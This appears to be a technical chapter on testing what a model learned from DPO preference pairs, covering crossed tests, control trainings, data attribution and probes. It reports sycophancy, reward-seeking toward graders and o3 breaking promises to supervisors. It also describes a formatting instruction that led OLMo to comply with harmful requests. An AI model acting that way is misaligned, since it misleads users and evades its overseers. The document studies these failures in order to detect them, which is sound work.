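A trainer can search the pairs for features a model could learn, but she has to test the trained model to find out which ones it learned. If false agreement falls after DPO, the model may have learned the intended feature or a surface correlate, or almost any further training might have had the same effect. The tests below start with the one that rules out the fewest of these explanations.

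### Held-out pairs

The usual test is to set some pairs aside before training, then measure how often the trained model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in those pairs. A high score shows that the model has not just memorised its training pairs, but it doesn't show which feature the model learned, because the held-out pairs contain the same correlates as the training pairs. With the 1,000 invented pairs about false claims, a model that had learned only to prefer longer replies would score as well on the held-out pairs as one that had learned only to prefer corrections.

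Testing a model on new prompts can miss what it learned if those prompts are too similar to the training examples. In one experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model learned from examples in which users always proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the replies confirmed them. The trained model then confirmed wrong answers too. A test with only correct users would have missed this, so the study's test also included users who were wrong and users who proposed no answer.

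### A crossed test

A crossed test includes every combination of the intended feature and a surface correlate. Suppose every training prompt made a false claim in positive wording ("You can see…") and every chosen reply began with "No". If the trained model then contradicts the claim about the Great Wall, it may have learned to avoid false agreement, to disagree with users in general, or just to begin with "No".

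The trainer can tell these hypotheses apart by testing both true and false claims in each wording. The table does this with two facts: nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon with the naked eye, and people can often see the Moon in the daytime. The last three columns show what each hypothesis predicts.

| Prompt | Claim | Avoids false agreement | Disagrees with users | Begins with "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
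| "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon, right?" | False, positive | Disagrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "You can see the Moon in the daytime, right?" | True, positive | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| "You can't see the Moon in the daytime, can you?" | False, negative | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
| "You can't see the Great Wall from the Moon, can you?" | True, negative | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees |

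All three hypotheses predict the same result in the top row, the only kind of prompt the model saw in training, but they differ in the other rows. Each fact appears once in a true claim and once in a false one, so the comparison doesn't depend on which subject the model knows better. Whoever scores the replies should read them in full, because "No" is ambiguous after a negative question.

With many facts, the trainer can compare rates of agreement. Let $A$ be the rate in each cell, with $+$ for positive wording and $-$ for negative. Two contrasts summarise the result:

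$$T=\frac{A_{\text{true},+}+A_{\text{true},-}}{2}-\frac{A_{\text{false},+}+A_{\text{false},-}}{2},\qquad W=\frac{A_{\text{true},-}+A_{\text{false},-}}{2}-\frac{A_{\text{true},+}+A_{\text{false},+}}{2}.$$

$T$ rises if the model gets better at telling true claims from false ones, and $W$ rises if it learns to say "No". A general habit of disagreeing lowers all four rates. If it lowers them equally, neither contrast changes.

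Suppose the model agreed with 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones before training, whatever the wording. After training, it agrees with 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones when they are worded positively, and with 98% of true claims and 50% of false ones when they are worded negatively. $T$ has risen from 35 to 54 points and $W$ from 0 to 34, so the model learned more about the word "No" than about false claims. Testing only prompts like those in training, where agreement fell from 60% to 10%, would make the training look successful.

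The trainer can also vary properties of the replies independently. For new claims, she could write the warm and curt corrections and agreements described earlier, then compare their log-ratios relative to the reference model. If training changed only the preference for correcting, tone should have little effect on these log-ratios. Moya and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated reward model. They took 10,000 held-out responses, kept the intended features of each, and replaced its surface features eight times with those of other responses, so any change in the score had to come from the surface features. With a language model, though, this test measures only how the model ranks replies it is given, and the pirate experiments suggest that a model can rank replies as intended and still write something else.

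### Crossed tests of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) used half of such a design. In one condition, the model has answered a question correctly and the user suggests a wrong answer without evidence. In the other, the model has answered wrongly and receives a passage that supports the right answer. A good model would keep its answer in the first condition and change it in the second.

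After DPO training to keep correct answers under pressure, Llama-3.1-8B gave up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. But it also corrected its wrong answers less often, which a test of pressure alone would have missed. The correction rate fell by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note, and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as their own view.

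The same training made three of the four models yield less on all four datasets, but Ma and colleagues counted each of those three as less willing to update on three of the datasets. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely yielded before training and yielded more afterward. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both measures on a dataset of questions about obscure people and things, so the loss of willingness to update isn't inevitable. Adding pairs that reward updating on evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

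In this design, the user offers evidence only when the model's first answer is wrong, so it omits wrong answers challenged without evidence and right answers challenged with misleading evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tests the first case by measuring how often a model corrects a mistake when challenged without evidence. It finds that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model may write before answering. The sycophancy rates reported by Blank and colleagues may therefore not hold when models can write more, because their system prompt asked only for a concise answer.

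The user can also be right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. The study concludes that training a model to be sceptical of users can make it reject true information. With the study's own method, which also rewards the model's reasoning, a Mistral model accepted 64.8% of the corrections and a Qwen model 79.6%.

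A crossed test rules out only the correlates that the trainer included in it. A model that had learned to avoid false agreement by writing much longer replies would still pass the test in the table above. The test also doesn't show that the labels caused the change in behavior.

### Control trainings

To find out whether the labels caused an effect, the trainer can repeat the training with one thing changed. If she shuffles the labels, the text and loss stay the same, but the labels no longer carry information about which response is better. If she reverses them, the log-linear formula predicts weights of the same size and opposite sign, since $\mu$ changes sign and $\Sigma$ stays the same. If she trains only on the chosen responses, any effect that remains doesn't depend on the contrast with rejected responses.

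*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses all three controls to study an unrelated ability. The researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. In control trials, they add no vector. The score is the percentage of injection trials in which the model reports an injected thought, minus the percentage of control trials in which it does. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

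Among the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appears after DPO. The researchers trained the checkpoint from before DPO in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs from Dolci each time. The margins of error in the table are between 1.6 and 3.6 points.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (checkpoint before DPO) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
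| Another contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |
| Imitation of chosen responses | −13.5 |
| Imitation of chosen responses, with a penalty for drift | −15.6 |
| Imitation of rejected responses | −16.2 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses didn't help, even with a penalty that kept it close to the reference model. The two other contrastive methods worked about as well as standard DPO, so the ability depends on the contrast rather than the details of the DPO loss. Reversing the labels made the score worse than it was before training.

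The result for shuffled labels is harder to interpret. A score near zero means that the model couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart, and the study counts this as a failure. But the model started at −11.5, so training on shuffled labels moved it almost halfway to the DPO score. Some of that rise may reflect fewer false alarms, since a model that learned to answer "no" every time would also score 0. A trainer should therefore compare each control with both the starting model and the fully trained one, and look at the two rates separately.

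The researchers also left out one subject at a time, such as mathematics or safety, and found that no single subject was necessary, since the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single subject gave scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data.

The shuffled-label and reversed-label controls show that the labels matter, but they can't identify which feature the model learned. Shuffling the labels removes their link to every feature, and reversing them reverses each link. If a model corrected users only because it had learned to say "No", shuffled labels would remove the effect and reversed labels would probably reverse it, just as they would if the model had learned the intended feature.

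### Controls that change the content

Another experiment in the same study helps with this problem. The researchers suspected that models fail to report injected thoughts because earlier training taught them to deny any internal states. They built five sets of about 1,000 pairs and used each to train five models, with the same recipe for each model. In two sets, the chosen response claimed internal states, or something that plays the same role, and the rejected one denied them. Two more sets tested style, with emotional language chosen over flat language in one and tentative language chosen over firm language in the other. The last set was a random sample from Dolci.

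Pairs that rewarded claiming internal states improved detection most consistently and kept false alarms near zero. Pairs that rewarded emotional language also raised the number of reported thoughts, but false alarms rose sharply. Rewarding tentative language had no effect. The firm responses in that set included both claims and denials, so tentativeness didn't correlate with claiming internal states. The improvement therefore came from what the responses claimed, not from an emotional or tentative tone.

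A trainer could use this design by training one copy of her model on her real pairs and others on pairs that differ only in length, only in tone or only in opening word. If the length-only pairs reduced false agreement as much as the real ones, length could explain her result.

### Reversing the labels on two authors

Blank and colleagues applied two of the controls to false agreement. They used the OLMo 3 preference pairs in which the chosen response always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Before DPO, OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer under pressure about 12% of the time. Training on the original labels raised this to 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Every model they studied answered all the test questions correctly at first, so a loss of knowledge can't explain the difference.

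Imitating the chosen responses from the full DPO dataset produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two authors seems to matter more than the chosen text alone. Qwen3 32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B on this test. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on pairs from different authors, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results.

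Reading the pairs would have suggested the opposite, because the labels usually discouraged visible false agreement. In the rare pairs where only one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

### Tracing a behaviour to its pairs

Control trainings test the effect of the whole dataset, so they don't show which pairs are responsible for a behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) identified the pairs responsible for an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction.

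In their example, a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. The model refused every time before and after DPO. When the user added "(no more than 50 words)", the model still refused every time before DPO, but complied in 95% of attempts afterwards. Xiao and Aranguri found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real conversations, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

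They first needed a vector for the new behaviour. From 8,000 generated requests, they kept the 150 on which only the combination of DPO and a formatting instruction produced a harmful answer. They ran the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted. For request $p_j$, let $r_j^{\text{before}}$ and $r_j^{\text{after}}$ be the two answers, and let $\bar a$ be the average activations. The behaviour vector is

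$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[\bar a(p_j,r_j^{\text{after}})-\bar a(p_j,r_j^{\text{before}})\big].$$

Each preference pair gets a vector of its own, and its score is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$d_i=\bar a(x_i,y_{c,i})-\bar a(x_i,y_{r,i}),\qquad \text{score}_i=\cos(v,d_i).$$

A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the model's new answers differ from its old ones. Xiao and Aranguri checked $v$, which they call a probe, by adding it to the earlier model's activations. This made harmful answers more common when the request had a formatting instruction but hardly changed how often they occurred otherwise.

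They then scored all 378,000 pairs in the DPO dataset. In the top-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-scoring pairs had the opposite labels. Finally, they changed the dataset in three ways and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint.

| Change to the pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
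| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, ranking them with the probe worked better than ranking them with a language model that judged toxicity or with a method based on gradients. Both alternatives beat the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradients and $500 with the judge. Removing pairs didn't noticeably harm the model's mathematics or instruction-following, while swapping labels slightly lowered its mathematics scores. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

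### What the retraining shows

The retraining results are much stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone. Removing about 8% of the pairs prevented most of the behaviour, so those pairs helped to cause it. Swapping the labels reduced the behaviour further, which may be because it also rewards refusals, as it did with the LMArena votes.

The third change removes far more data. Twenty models wrote the responses. If they had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would include a response from at least one of any four models, so part of the 84% may come from training on fewer pairs. Each of the four rankings also gave a different set of four models, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with its closest match among the 150 requests. It is therefore too early to conclude that four particular models are responsible.

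The experiment also doesn't explain why a word limit made the difference. The top-scoring pairs often contained detailed instructions about tone and format. GPT-4o graded the responses in the dataset, and perhaps it gave credit for following those instructions even when the request was harmful. But a judge that ranked pairs by both toxicity and instruction-following reduced the behaviour no more than one that used toxicity alone. The five highest-scoring pairs all asked for crude, explicit or mocking writing, yet the trained model also complied with a request for commercial misinformation. Retraining identified pairs that mattered, but it didn't show which of their features the model had generalised from.

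The method also does not work for every behaviour. Blank and colleagues tried it on OLMo 3's sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs without reducing it. They conclude that the cause is spread thinly across the dataset. Random samples of about 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full effect, which supports this. However, according to their formula, they took the activations for the new answers from the trained model, while Xiao and Aranguri took all activations from the model before DPO. This difference might have weakened the ranking.

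Tracing therefore seems to work best when a behaviour comes from a minority of pairs that resemble it. If one sycophantic model wrote every chosen response, there may be no such minority to remove, and the trainer would have to change who writes the responses or how they are labelled.

### Changing what the model expects to be rewarded

A model might correct false claims because it expects a grader to reward corrections. It would then pass a crossed test as long as it held that expectation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes its grader wants. Their work concerns reinforcement learning with automatic graders rather than preference pairs, but in both cases good behaviour can have more than one possible cause.

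To change one of the model's beliefs, the researchers train it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if the new belief were true. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. Stating the preference in the prompt would be easier, but the model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested.

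Instilling only one belief would give an ambiguous result. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that the documents may also just remind the model of comprehensions.

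They therefore put the grader in conflict with another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature $f$ and the other authority wants its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. With $R$ for the rate at which each copy's output has the feature, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other authority, the result is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

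If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the gap would be zero. A positive gap means the model's output shifts toward the grader's preference. Most comparisons use the gap in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well than the others.

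### Results on o3 and their limits

The main results come from four checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap on three harmless matters of coding style grew during training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

The next experiment applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

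| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards task completion therefore changed little, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it mostly keep its promise. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all mentioned honesty so often.

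The gap also grew in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For comprehensions versus loops, the gap averaged 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues discuss several limits. The rise during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks are short. Differences in how believable the documents are could favour one authority, though this wouldn't easily explain a change between checkpoints. Training on the documents might alter more than the intended belief. The method also took a lot of adjustment, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its behaviour. A more capable model might notice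 that someone had changed its beliefs.

A trainer could adapt the method to test for false agreement. She would train one copy of her model on documents saying that raters reward agreement while users want corrections, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy then agreed with false claims much more often than the second, the model's honesty would depend on its beliefs about what raters reward. DPO doesn't need a grader during training, so a model trained only on pairs may have no such beliefs to change, but most current models also go through reinforcement learning.

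### Why a probe is not enough

Reading the model's reasons from its activations would be simpler, but linear probes can't establish those reasons on their own. A probe can often detect a concept in the activations, such as whether a statement is true. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, an accurate probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

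In false agreement, the model agrees with a claim that it internally represents as false. A probe could correctly identify the claim as false from the model's activations even as the model replies "Yes, that's right".

The standard way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on the information a probe reads is to remove that information and see whether the behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models. The test works only if the removal is complete and leaves other information intact.

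*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively while labeling statements true or false. The paper ranked the SAE features of the model's activations twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

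Removing features that appeared in both rankings changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, although it shifted the probe's reading much more. Removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only features exists partly because the shared features were chosen for their influence on the answer. The gap was also smaller when the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other, with 12.2% of answers changing for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Even so, a feature's importance to the probe was a poor guide to its importance for the answer.

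Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "true" to "false", whether or not "false" was correct. A trainer who removes a supposed truth feature should therefore check which way the answers change, as well as how many change.

A probe can also miss a change in behaviour. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO to reduce sycophancy by 93% in Mistral-7B and 46% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The models' signal that a statement was wrong hardly changed. Pandey measured how well a probe for this signal carried over between plain factual statements and users' false beliefs, and the result stayed within 0.05 of its value before DPO, on a scale from 0 to 1. A trainer who looked only at the probe would have concluded that the training had done almost nothing.
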